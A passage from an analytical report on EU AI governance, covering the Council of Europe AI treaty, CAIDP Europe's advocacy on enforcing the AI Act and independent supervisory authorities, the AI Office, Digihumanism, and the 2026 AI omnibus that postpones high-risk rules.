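The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October, it still needed four more, and because the EU is not a member state, at least three of those had to come from member states. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it was not in force in early December 2026, even if other countries had ratified it in the meantime.

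Three signatories have made declarations about private companies. Norway chose the full rules, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act, and added that other EU laws might contribute. This puts the EU on the stricter route, but the protection people get will depend on what the AI Act requires and how well the authorities enforce it.

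## Enforcing the AI Act and the case for digital humanism, 2024 to 2026

CAIDP Europe held its launch event on 21 May 2024, according to its *Upcoming events*, the same day that EU ministers gave the AI Act their final approval. Legislators had already settled the wording by then, so Caunes's organisation could influence only how the Commission, national governments and courts would apply the Act.

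### Rights, risk and innovation

CAIDP Europe's *Strategic Priority 1*, part of its three-year plan, begins by complaining that a "fake narrative" spread in policy circles during the negotiations, according to which innovation and fundamental rights inherently conflict. CAIDP Europe replies that, since at least the Enlightenment, people have measured innovation by how far it improves human life and serves the common good.

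This reply depends on a definition of innovation and does not address companies' objection, which was mostly about cost. A company can agree that innovation should benefit people and still think a particular rule costs too much. In an open letter, 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" for firms that build foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many uses. The letter appears in *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

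CAIDP Europe has a stronger objection to the Act's risk-based approach. It feared that people who learn to accept risks will end up accepting human rights violations "as collateral damage". Article 9 gives this fear some support, because it requires the supplier of a high-risk system to identify risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Suppose a recruitment tool rejects qualified disabled applicants slightly more often than other qualified applicants. The supplier might call the remaining difference acceptable even though a rejected applicant might have a good claim under equality law.

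But a law can use risk to decide where to intervene and still protect rights. Even EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which opposes weakening the Act, credits it with banning some types of AI because of the risks to fundamental and consumer rights. One of the bans covers social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The Act still permits many common forms of scoring, such as credit checks, under its high-risk rules, but *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* argues that the ban is drafted flexibly enough to be a useful protection for individuals, alongside the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. CAIDP Europe evidently saw some value in the ban too, because it urged the Dutch data protection authority to leave no loopholes in it.

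Human rights law also involves weighing interests, since it allows proportionate restrictions on many rights. The contrast between rights and risk is therefore less sharp than CAIDP Europe made it. But CAIDP Europe was right to ask, in *EU AI Office* (2024), for safeguards so that risk assessment and compliance with the Act "do not make fundamental rights violations permissible". A supplier whose system discriminates should not be able to use compliance with the Act as a defence.

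### The lobbying figures

CAIDP Europe also blamed unequal access to politicians. According to its *Our Values*, members of the European Parliament registered 227 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 185 (81%) were with industry and trade associations.

The first number is wrong. Corporate Europe Observatory, the source of the figures, counted 277 meetings, so industry's share was two-thirds. CAIDP Europe probably mistyped a digit, because its figures for meetings with senior Commission officials match the source exactly. The imbalance is still large after the correction. Civil society had only about one in ten of the Parliament's meetings, and industry's share had risen from 56% in 2019–2022.

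The parliamentary data also stop on 12 October 2023 and include only meetings that members chose to register under a title mentioning AI. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later gave a figure of 78% for the Commission in 2023, but its wording leaves unclear whether the figure refers to officials or to meetings.

The number of meetings is an imperfect measure of influence, because an industry with thousands of firms will naturally ask for more of them than a few dozen charities. Changes to the proposed law are better evidence. In March 2023, the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and members registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other. The Parliament later chose lighter duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to lobbying, although some members had opposed the original proposal, arguing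 that it would cover many harmless uses.

### What CAIDP Europe wanted from the finished law

Its most specific request concerned the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to carry out before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe who will use the system and on whom, what harm it could do, and how they will respond if something goes wrong. CAIDP Europe wanted them to use the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as the benchmark. A welfare office would then have to assess whether its system was compatible with rights such as non-discrimination, instead of listing harms in general terms. CAIDP Europe also wanted to help draft the assessments, which made sense because the Act leaves the template to the Commission's AI Office.

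The organisation also worried about technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what the law means in practice. CAIDP Europe promised to stop "BigTech" from using the process to rewrite the rules, if necessary by going to court. Usable standards would be hard to write without engineers from large companies, who often know the technology best, but outsiders can check the standards only if they can read them. CAIDP Europe therefore asked the AI Office how it would apply an EU court judgment of March 2024 on free access to such standards.

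CAIDP Europe wanted suppliers to enter high-risk systems in the EU's database, as the Act requires. It also called on public authorities to keep their own registers, covering each system from its purchase to the end of its use. For security uses, which the Act and the treaty largely exempt, it asked for a dedicated register and a ban on mass surveillance practices such as automated facial recognition. A public register of this kind would go well beyond the Act, which puts even ordinary police systems in a non-public part of the database.

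The Act's complaint procedure offers no compensation, so CAIDP Europe planned to test cases in court and to use the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers.

CAIDP Europe's advice on the Act's definition of AI was less successful. In comments to the AI Office, it proposed defining AI as a machine-based system that produces predictions, decisions or other outputs that "may mimic human behaviour". It wanted to separate systems that affect safety or rights from simple software. But the proposal leaves out the Act's main test, which is whether a system infers how to produce its outputs, so an ordinary payroll program could arguably count as AI. Guidelines also could not have changed the legal definition.

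### "Complete independence"

All these safeguards depend on the national market surveillance authorities. Thirty-four organisations, including CAIDP Europe, wrote to Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, on 25 June 2024. In the letter, BEUC's *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), they asked him to tell governments that every such authority must be free from government instructions and from political or corporate pressure.

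The signatories objected to some of the first choices. Denmark had picked its Agency for Digital Government, whose job includes carrying out the government's policies for a digital public sector. Italy had chosen its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency, whose head had appeared in a picture from a governing-party rally. The Danish example is stronger, because an agency that promotes AI in public offices would find it awkward to punish those offices. The Italian picture suggests political sympathy but does not show that anyone gave the agency instructions.

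Caunes welcomed how quickly the Commission and governments were setting up the system. But in CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*, she said that "effective enforcement requires ensuring the complete independence" of the authorities "in compliance with the EU AI Act". Her organisation added that the EU court had clarified this obligation, and that the authorities had to be independent of both the state and the market, not just operationally independent.

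Article 70 of the AI Act requires authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", as BEUC accurately quoted, but it does not contain the stronger phrase "complete independence". *GDPR in practice* (2024), by the EU's rights agency FRA, shows that this is the GDPR's standard for data protection authorities.

The court's best-known judgments on the phrase are also about data protection. In *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2010), it ruled against German states for placing some of their data protection authorities under government scrutiny. It later ruled against Austria for tying its authority too closely to the civil service, and against Hungary for ending its supervisor's term early. *The CJEU affirms that data protection authorities are independent* describes the concern in the Hungarian case as "prior compliance", meaning that officials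 who fear for their jobs may do what the government wants before anyone asks.

The German judgment partly supports Caunes, because the court began with a definition that could apply to Article 70. It said the ordinary meaning of independence for a public body is freedom to act without instructions or pressure. But the court then relied on the word "complete" to rule out indirect influence as well, and Article 70 lacks that word. The court used a similar general meaning in a 2021 case about Germany's energy regulator, but the energy directives expressly barred regulators from taking government instructions, whereas Article 70 has no such ban.

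Caunes's argument was stronger for some of the most sensitive uses. gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) reproduces Article 74(8), which covers high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control and justice. For these uses, states must choose a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including complete independence, under the EU's directive on police data. A government therefore cannot put an ordinary ministry department in charge of overseeing police AI, but it has a reasonable argument for doing so with recruitment software.

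Governments can also point out that ministries already supervise the safety of many products, and that the AI Act uses many of the same enforcement methods. BEUC accepted that this may be normal for other products but argued that AI is different because of its reach and its effects on people's rights. That is a good reason to want more independent supervisors, but it does not show that the Act already requires them everywhere. The signatories implicitly recognised some uncertainty by asking the Commission for clarification.

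### The dispute over data protection authorities

Data protection authorities might have seemed the obvious choice to enforce the AI Act, since EU law already guarantees their complete independence. On 16 July 2024 their joint board asked governments to put them in charge of high-risk AI in policing, migration and justice, and of other high-risk systems likely to affect people's rights. They also wanted to be the single point of contact for the public. *Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems* (2024), from the French authority CNIL, explains that the authorities already had experience with AI's effects on rights and could coordinate the Act with the GDPR.

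CAIDP Europe warned that giving the job to them, or to the national coordinators who enforce the EU's law on online platforms, could have a "negative spill-over effect on their independence" and make enforcement uneven across Europe. It did not explain how their independence could suffer. The worry is probably that if an authority had complete independence under one law and a weaker guarantee under another, the government could influence it, perhaps through the budget or staffing of its AI work.

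The risk is real but seems manageable, because the GDPR still protects the authority's original work and a government could extend the higher level of independence to the whole body. If governments passed over data protection authorities, they would have to rely on bodies with weaker guarantees or build new ones to the same standard. Underfunding may be the more immediate problem. CAIDP Europe itself cited the rights agency's finding that a lack of resources undermines enforcement.

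Member states have since moved slowly and made different choices. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, 21 of the 27 had not submitted a national law to implement the Act, and 13 had not announced their authorities. The other 14 had plans, though two lacked their government's endorsement. Most gave the work to existing bodies, often to several at once. Only some included their data protection authority. Enforcement was therefore becoming uneven, as CAIDP Europe had predicted, but largely because the Act lets each state choose its authorities.

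Denmark and Italy kept the agencies that the letter had criticised. The delays continued into 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, still listed late designations among the obstacles to applying the Act on time.

### The EU AI Office

On 29 May 2024, the Commission announced the structure of the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and helps coordinate the national authorities. In a preliminary analysis soon afterwards, CAIDP Europe welcomed the timing but regretted the "opacity" around the decision. It compared the new units with the old ones and concluded that the office was a "slight adaptation" of an existing directorate for AI and digital industry.

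This observation is useful because the old directorate's name combined AI policy with support for industry. CAIDP Europe asked what role the Commission's justice department, which handles fundamental rights, would play and how the office would work with the teams that enforce EU law on online platforms. It also complained that the office's first webinar, on risk assessment, had not discussed fundamental rights.

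Adapting an existing team had some merit, since its staff knew the law and could start quickly. But in its analysis, CAIDP Europe did not ask for the office to be independent of the Commission, although it wanted national authorities to have "organic and functional independence", meaning independence in structure and work. The office is part of the Commission's digital department and uses its staff, as Pinto notes. It therefore supervises the most powerful models while answering to politicians who also want Europe to build them.

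Some of the fears about rights and participation proved justified. CAIDP took part in drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models and protested that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights "optional". CAIDP Europe had also called for a participatory process to implement the Act, but according to EDRi, by July 2025 the Commission had still not set up the Act's advisory forum for civil society, companies and academics.

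### What Digihumanism stands for

Digihumanism, Caunes's next organisation, has published much less about its aims, or at least has made them harder to find. Her conference profile mentions international work in favour of "rights-based, democratic approaches" to governing AI and digital technology, but it does not set out a programme or identify the laws Digihumanism wants to change.

In 2024, while at CAIDP Europe, Caunes spoke on a panel in Greece about the AI Act as a "balance exercise" and gave a talk in Florence called "Challenges of AI: A Mapping Exercise". The event listings give only the titles, so the talks add little to what is known of her views. The fullest statement of an outlook similar to digital humanism is CAIDP Europe's plan, which aims to put people "at the start, center and end of innovation". Digihumanism may share that aim, but the plan is from the earlier organisation.

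Digihumanism is easy to confuse with the Vienna-based Digital Humanism Initiative, an international network of scholars, policy makers and people from industry that also bases its work on human rights and democracy. The network's ideas go back to the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism of May 2019, which Metakides (2026) quotes in *Digital Humanism* on online monopolies, extremism, surveillance and the loss of privacy. The manifesto is evidence of the Vienna group's views, and Caunes's profile does not mention it.

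### The AI omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a law to amend the AI Act. It wanted to reduce the burden on companies and deal with practical problems, chiefly that national authorities and technical standards were not ready. The proposal's main measure was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. For listed uses such as recruitment and welfare, the rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

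EFAMA, which represents European fund managers, welcomed the delay. The case for it is fairly strong at first glance, since companies can hardly follow standards that do not exist. Opponents had argued in EDRi's letter, months before the formal proposal, that industry was mainly responsible for the standards being late and should not benefit from it. Governments had also contributed to the problem by failing to appoint authorities on time.

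Negotiators agreed on the final text on 7 May 2026. The postponement affects several safeguards that CAIDP Europe had defended. Public offices do not yet have to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, and suppliers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements that the standards are supposed to explain. People refused a benefit must also wait for the Act's right to an explanation. The original bans, which have applied since February 2025, do not depend on the high-risk timetable.

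Some of the loss could be permanent, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply either way. A later start gives companies more time to sell other systems that may never have to meet the requirements.

Amnesty International and eight other groups asked the Parliament and governments to reject the agreed text, which they believed weakened the Act and rewarded industry lobbying. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), they also objected to using an omnibus to reopen hard-won rights protections. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, found several changes worthwhile, such as clearer responsibilities and a better fit with sector-specific laws, but it also worried that the postponements would weaken the Act in practice.

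Lobbying was again part of the argument. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* reports that Meta had held 38 meetings with members of the Parliament from three right-wing and far-right groups since the 2024 election, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the whole previous term. The omnibus was a priority in the 38 meetings, but they also covered other subjects.

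Caunes's view of the omnibus is unknown, as no statement on it by her or Digihumanism has come to light. She, CAIDP Europe and Digihumanism are not among the 43 organisations and nine academics who signed the July 2025 letter, and Digihumanism is not one of the nine groups behind the 2026 appeal. Her absence from the signatories does not show whether she supported or opposed the changes.
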